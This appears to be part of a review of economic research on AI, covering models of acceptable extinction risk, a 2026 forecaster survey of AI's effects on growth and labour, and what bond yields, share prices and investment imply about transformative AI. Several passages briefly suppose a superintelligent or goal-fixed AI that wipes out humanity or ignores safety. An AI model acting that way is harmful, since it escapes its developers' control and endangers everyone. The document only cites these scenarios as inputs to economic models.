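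The case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the warning arrives at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if people discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption may be better because it reveals problems sooner. That argument suits harms that people can survive and repair, such as fraud or disinformation, but not extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it. Acemoglu and Lensman measure all harm in lost output, so their model does not include extinction either, and they note that the trade-off between harm and consumption may differ when survival is at stake.

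### Whether faster growth raises the total risk

In Jones's model, stopping carries no risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2025) drop that assumption, since a world that stops growing keeps the dangerous technologies it already has. According to Growiec and Prettner, the yearly chance of extinction in this model rises with consumption and falls as people spend a larger share of output on safety. As people get richer, they value their lives more and spend more on safety, so the danger may rise at first and fall later. In an earlier version, Aschenbrenner called this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets's hump-shaped curve for inequality.

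If extinction risk falls once people are rich enough, faster growth can lower the total risk because people spend less time in the dangerous stage. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 percent until people are ten times richer than today and zero after that. At 2 percent annual growth, this takes 115 years and the total risk is about 11 percent. At 10 percent, it takes 23 years and the total risk is 2.3 percent.

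Faster growth does not reduce total risk if the danger comes from inventing new technologies instead of living with existing ones. If each doubling of income brings a fixed chance of a fatal discovery, people face the same total risk on the way to a given income however quickly they reach it. AI could be dangerous in both ways, and the balance between them determines whether slowing down helps.

The result also requires people to respond to the danger. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI whose goals became fixed before anyone recognised the side effects of growth, so that nobody spends anything on safety. In the simplest version, the yearly risk equals ε times the logarithm of consumption, and humanity's expected survival time is

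√(π / (2 × ε × g))

With ε at 0.001, the expected future lasts about 300 years at 1.75 percent growth and 72 years at 30 percent growth. Faster growth shortens the expected future here, but the effect reverses if safety spending rises with income. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's planner ensures this, but competing companies and governments may not.

### Where the extinction probability comes from

None of these models explains the probability of extinction. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", and Growiec and Prettner describe their values for p₁ to p₄ as rough guesses. The formulas in which danger rises with consumption come closer to an explanation, but the modeller still chooses how steeply the danger rises. The equations for wages, profits and investment do not affect the likelihood of a fatal accident.

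According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, Jones has two dangers in mind. Somebody could use AI to design something like a supervirus, or a superintelligent AI could wipe people out, perhaps without malice. The first danger depends on how many people can use powerful systems and what defences exist, and the second on how well developers can control what they build. An equation for extinction risk would probably need to include these factors. An economist could in principle link both dangers to competition between companies, but these models don't include companies racing to build AI.

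Models that assume a probability of extinction cannot estimate it, whereas DICE calculates the damage from a given path of emissions. The useful output of the extinction models is the largest risk worth accepting, which Jones can calculate without knowing the actual risk. Two people who agree that this limit is 5 percent can still reach opposite decisions if one thinks the actual risk is 1 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent.

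The comparison is still possible when people disagree about the probability, because only the average matters for a one-off risk. A person who thinks the danger is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 20 percent should use about 10 percent, which is above Jones's limits for risk aversion of 2 or 3 unless AI also lengthens lives. High estimates therefore raise the average a lot even when people are unsure of them, and a modeller who used the median expert estimate would miss this.

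Treating the probability of extinction as a separate input has another drawback. Jones writes that the futures in which AI raises living standards most are probably also the most dangerous. In his table, however, a reader can move from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption without changing the risk. With risk aversion of 2, this move raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, but the actual risk might rise much more.

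### Discounting, future people and tiny probabilities

These results are sensitive to the discount rate, as estimates of the social cost of carbon are, and this is a common objection to such calculations. The effect depends on when the danger comes. If extinction is certain but delayed, cutting the rate from 3 to 0.2 percent raises the shortest acceptable delay from 196 years to more than 3,500 in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case. If the risk is immediate, the effect can go either way. The same cut raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 88 percent under log utility, because the distant future is so rich, and lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08 percent when risk aversion is 1.5.

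Jones finds that if AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk of extinction falls to zero as the discount rate does. This is partly because ordinary growth would, over a long enough future, bring people close to maximum wellbeing without AI, so they would gain almost nothing from the gamble. Without ordinary growth, the acceptable risk would stay at 1/7 with risk aversion of 2, whatever the discount rate. When AI also halves the death rate, a low discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk, to about 91 percent in Jones's calculation. That result assumes that the medical gain lasts forever and would never arrive without AI, so it is a weak basis for a real gamble.

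In Jones's simple model, counting future people does not change how much extinction risk is acceptable, even though extinction would prevent countless lives. Future people lose everything if the gamble fails and share the gains if it succeeds, so their number multiplies both the losses and the gains and cancels out. This reasoning assumes that a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and Jones notes that many people disagree. If extinction also destroyed something worth as much as all present wellbeing, such as the continuation of human culture, the highest acceptable risk with risk aversion of 2 would fall from 1/7 to 1/13.

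Future people matter more for decisions about safety spending, because the spending protects them at no cost to them. Jones's results for spending with no weight on future generations are therefore a cautious starting point. People also disagree about what an AI that served future people would do. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI told to maximize total wellbeing might create a vast population with lives barely worth living, while one told to maximize average wellbeing might prefer very few people.

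Tiny probabilities cause problems when possible gains or losses are unlimited. Jones finds it unappealing that log utility would justify almost certain extinction for a tiny chance of infinite consumption, so he prefers higher risk aversion. The loss from extinction is finite, because wellbeing falls to zero, whereas marginal utility in Weitzman's theorem is unbounded.

If the possible loss is finite, a small risk of extinction justifies spending only a small amount to avoid it. At $10 million a life, avoiding a one in a million risk of extinction is worth about $10 for each person alive, or $3.4 billion for the United States. The total grows without limit only when people give the same weight to everyone who might ever live, without discounting.

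## Probabilities of extreme outcomes: forecasters and financial markets

The models of extinction risk require a probability that must come from outside the model, and most models of growth and wages do not assign probabilities to their results. Researchers can get probabilities by asking people who study the economy or have a record of accurate forecasts. They can also try to infer investors' beliefs from the prices they pay.

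### A survey of forecasters

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 specialists who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours and paid experts 100 dollars an hour, but only 3 percent of the experts invited finished it. Only two of the economists came from the researchers' list of well-known names.

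Each respondent gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home, and research that used to take years takes months or days. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people, but the scenarios do not specify how many firms use it.

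On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. Unlike in the Anthropic Institute's survey, respondents then directly forecast the US economy, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

| Economists' median forecast | Latest figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
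|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, over five years | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

These forecasts are mild for a world in which machines outperform people at most tasks. The US economy grew faster between 1951 and 1973, at 4.06 percent a year, and Korinek and Suh's model gives 18 percent once machines can do everything. The AI specialists had the highest median forecast of any group, 5.3 percent for 2050 under rapid progress.

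The economists explained that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population to hold growth back. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data in the survey.

### What a median leaves out

The economists' median forecasts of growth to 2030 are 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. Weighting them by the average probabilities gives

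0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

which is almost exactly the overall forecast of 2.5 percent. The rapid scenario raises the result by only about 0.14 points.

Suppose the economists had instead expected growth of 30 percent under rapid progress, with everything else unchanged. The average would rise to 6.2 percent, but the median would hardly move. Karger and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 1.36 points for growth outside the rapid scenario and 1.98 points within it. If both distributions are normal, the median is 2.4 percent when rapid progress brings 3.3 percent growth, and 2.6 percent when it brings 30 percent or any higher rate.

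A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile would show the difference if the rapid scenario had a 14 percent probability, but not if it had a 9 percent probability. At least half of the economists gave that scenario a probability of 10 percent or less.

Medians can also combine groups with very different expectations. Under rapid progress, the superforecasters' median for labour force participation in 2050 is 54.6 percent. Ten of them expect growth of at least 5 percent by 2030 in that scenario, and their median participation rate is 30 percent, compared with 59 percent among the others. Economists who expect growth that fast also tend to expect lower participation than other economists, with medians of 46.6 and 58 percent respectively.

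### Uncertainty and disagreement

Respondents also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for some outcomes. For growth to 2030, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.0 and 4.0 percent overall, and 1.2 and 5.5 percent under rapid progress. Taking the median of each percentile removes most of the disagreement between people, so the researchers also fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions.

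The averaged distribution has much wider tails for 2050. Under rapid progress, its 90th percentile for growth is 8.43 percent, and it gives a 14.3 percent chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults will be in the labour force. Because the rapid scenario has a probability of 14 percent, this adds about 2 percentage points to the overall chance of such low participation. With today's population, a fall in participation from 62 to 45 percent would remove about 46 million people from the labour force.

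Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into parts:

- 78.7 percent comes from each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
- 16.1 percent comes from disagreement about growth within the same scenario
- 4.9 percent comes from each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur
- 0.3 percent comes from disagreement about the probabilities of the scenarios

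They conclude that economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will become. Cunningham had concluded the opposite from his collection of growth forecasts.

This result depends on the economists expecting growth to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than in the other scenarios, so it hardly matters how likely each of them thinks rapid progress is. The paper also gives an example with two invented forecasters, who expect 6 and 8 percent growth under rapid progress and about 2 percent otherwise, and who are more certain about growth within each scenario than the real economists are. In this example, differences between scenarios account for 89 percent of the variance.

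Two people who both assume rapid progress may also imagine different AI systems, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics. A separate panel of experts surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

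### Tails that three percentiles cannot show

The survey told respondents to enter growth of −100 percent for any percentile at which human economic activity had ceased. Someone who saw a 5 percent chance of extinction would never enter −100 percent, because that outcome lies below the 10th percentile. This matters because some experts give extinction a substantial probability. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI leads to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Many of the researchers invited did not respond.

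The estimated chance of very fast growth also depends on the shape assumed for the tail. The researchers fitted normal distributions, which have thin tails, to the growth forecasts. For a forecaster whose answers under rapid progress match the economists' medians, with a middle forecast of 3.3 percent and a 90th percentile of 5.5 percent, a normal distribution implies a chance of about 1 in 20,000 that growth exceeds 10 percent. If the chance of exceeding a given growth rate instead fell with the cube of that rate above the 90th percentile, the figure would be 1.7 percent. The survey provides no basis for choosing between the two.

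### Interest rates and transformative AI

Investors have a financial reason to form accurate beliefs. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future or not to be alive, and when they save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

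In a simple version of this argument, the real interest rate is

r = δ + η × g + h

The first two terms are the discount rate that Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. With δ at 1 percent, η at 1, growth of 2 percent and no extinction risk, the rate is 3 percent. It rises to 11 percent if people expect either 10 percent growth or an 8 percent yearly risk of extinction with growth unchanged. A high rate could therefore reflect expectations of fast growth or of extinction.

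Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link in data from 89 countries, using professional forecasts of inflation. But growth in these data never came close to 30 percent a year, their threshold for transformative AI.

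They consider share prices much harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them. If profits grow in line with consumption, the two effects cancel when η is 1, and faster growth lowers share prices when η is above 1. Expecting extinction lowers share prices in any case.

A bond's price depends on all the outcomes that investors consider possible, so an unlikely scenario moves interest rates only a little. The table shows how a 14 percent chance of each outcome would change the yearly rate on a ten-year bond, assuming η is 1 and growth is otherwise 2 percent.

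| Outcome with a 14 percent chance | Change in the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 3.3 percent a year | +0.2 points |
| Growth of 30 percent a year | +1.4 points |
| Extinction before the bond pays out | +1.5 points |
| Investors' consumption falls to half of today's | −1.8 points |

If investors agreed with the economists in the survey, the rapid scenario would raise rates by 0.2 points, which would be hard to notice among the effects of government borrowing and central bank policy. Very fast growth cannot raise the rate by more than extinction does, because at worst the bond becomes worthless to its owner. A loss of consumption, however, can lower the rate without limit. With η at 2, the last row becomes −5.3 points. This is the effect behind Weitzman's theorem, and it means that an expectation of growth may not show up in rates if investors also fear becoming poorer.

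### Shares as insurance against a singularity

Fast growth may not make people who buy bonds and shares richer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Board (not the Chen who modelled lost spending), treats a singularity as a disaster for ordinary investors. In its example, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the ordinary household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. The gains go to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the household cannot buy. Some of the companies that will profit may not exist yet.

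Listed AI shares are the household's only insurance, and the insurance is partial. In the singularity, their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while those of other shares rise to 1.2 times. With Chen's risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then also worth about three times as much to the household as before.

If a singularity has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, AI shares in the model sell for about twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares. The model's inputs give prices of about 27 and 13 times yearly dividends, compared with 9.5 times for both if no singularity is possible. If half of all singularities killed everyone, the prices would fall to about 14 and 10 times dividends, because nobody could collect dividends after an extinction. If there is no risk of extinction and the yearly chance of a singularity is above about 2.8 percent, the price of AI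 shares becomes infinite.

The same inputs imply that a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity lowers the safe interest rate by about 2.4 percentage points, whereas Chow and colleagues would expect explosive growth to raise it. The predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about who receives the growth. Chen's starting interest rate is an implausible 12.8 percent, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

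AI agents produced everything in Chen's paper except the preface, where Chen warns that one result is wrong as written. That result, that investors would rather block AI development because they cannot insure themselves, holds only if the model excludes extinction. The doubled valuation does not depend on this result, but the 1 percent is an assumption. High prices for AI shares could also mean that investors simply expect large profits.

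### Booms inferred from investment

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer beliefs from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter report forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. In their model, a company's optimal capital stock is proportional to its productivity, so spending on this scale is justified only if AI makes the sector about 2.7 times as productive.

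This jump alone would add 5 percentage points to US growth by 2030, several times Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, which gives a 25 percent chance of no further jump, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. After two further jumps, the AI sector would be about 20 times as productive as before the boom. In the abstract, the extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, although the introduction puts the most extreme case at about 40.

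For the years after 2030, they use share prices to estimate a 4 percent chance each year of a jump in the AI sector's productivity. Averaged over all years, including those without a jump, this adds almost 7 percent a year to the sector's productivity. If the economy starts from their mildest scenario, extra growth by 2050 adds up to 30 percentage points on the expected path and 58 at the 90th percentile. If it starts from the most extreme scenario, the totals are 200 and about 400.

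Despite the faster growth, the safe interest rate in the model rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points. Uncertainty offsets much of the effect of faster growth on the safe rate, as in Weitzman's interest-rate formula. If this is right, a small rise in real rates does not show that investors expect little from AI.

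Investment reflects what companies hope for, and they can be wrong. The forecast spending for 2026 equals 2.4 percent of US GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, which ended in a crash. The model has no crashes and assumes that wages and financing adjust without friction, so even its lowest scenario is a success. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chance of another boom to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than estimating it.

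### Why markets may not price extreme outcomes

Chow and colleagues conclude that real interest rates are a promising way to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, to the extent that markets use information efficiently. Markets might not do so for events this extreme, for several reasons.

An investor who expects extinction can profit from that belief only if other investors come to share it while there is still time to spend the money. An investor who expects explosive growth can bet on rising interest rates, but the bet pays most when almost everyone is rich and an extra dollar matters least. Both may have to wait many years and could lose money in the meantime if rates fall for unrelated reasons. Few professional investors can hold a losing position that long, because their clients may withdraw their money.

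Some of the relevant assets are not for sale, as in Chen's model, so their prices cannot reflect what ordinary investors fear. Traders also have no past singularity to learn from.

Even if markets worked perfectly, a price would depend on both the probability of an event and how much a dollar is worth to investors when it happens. Suppose a contract pays one dollar after a singularity and investors have a risk aversion of 4. The contract is worth about the same whether they see a 1 percent chance of a singularity that halves their consumption or a 5 percent chance of one that cuts it by a quarter. It is therefore impossible to tell from the price alone whether investors fear an unlikely catastrophe or a more likely but smaller loss.
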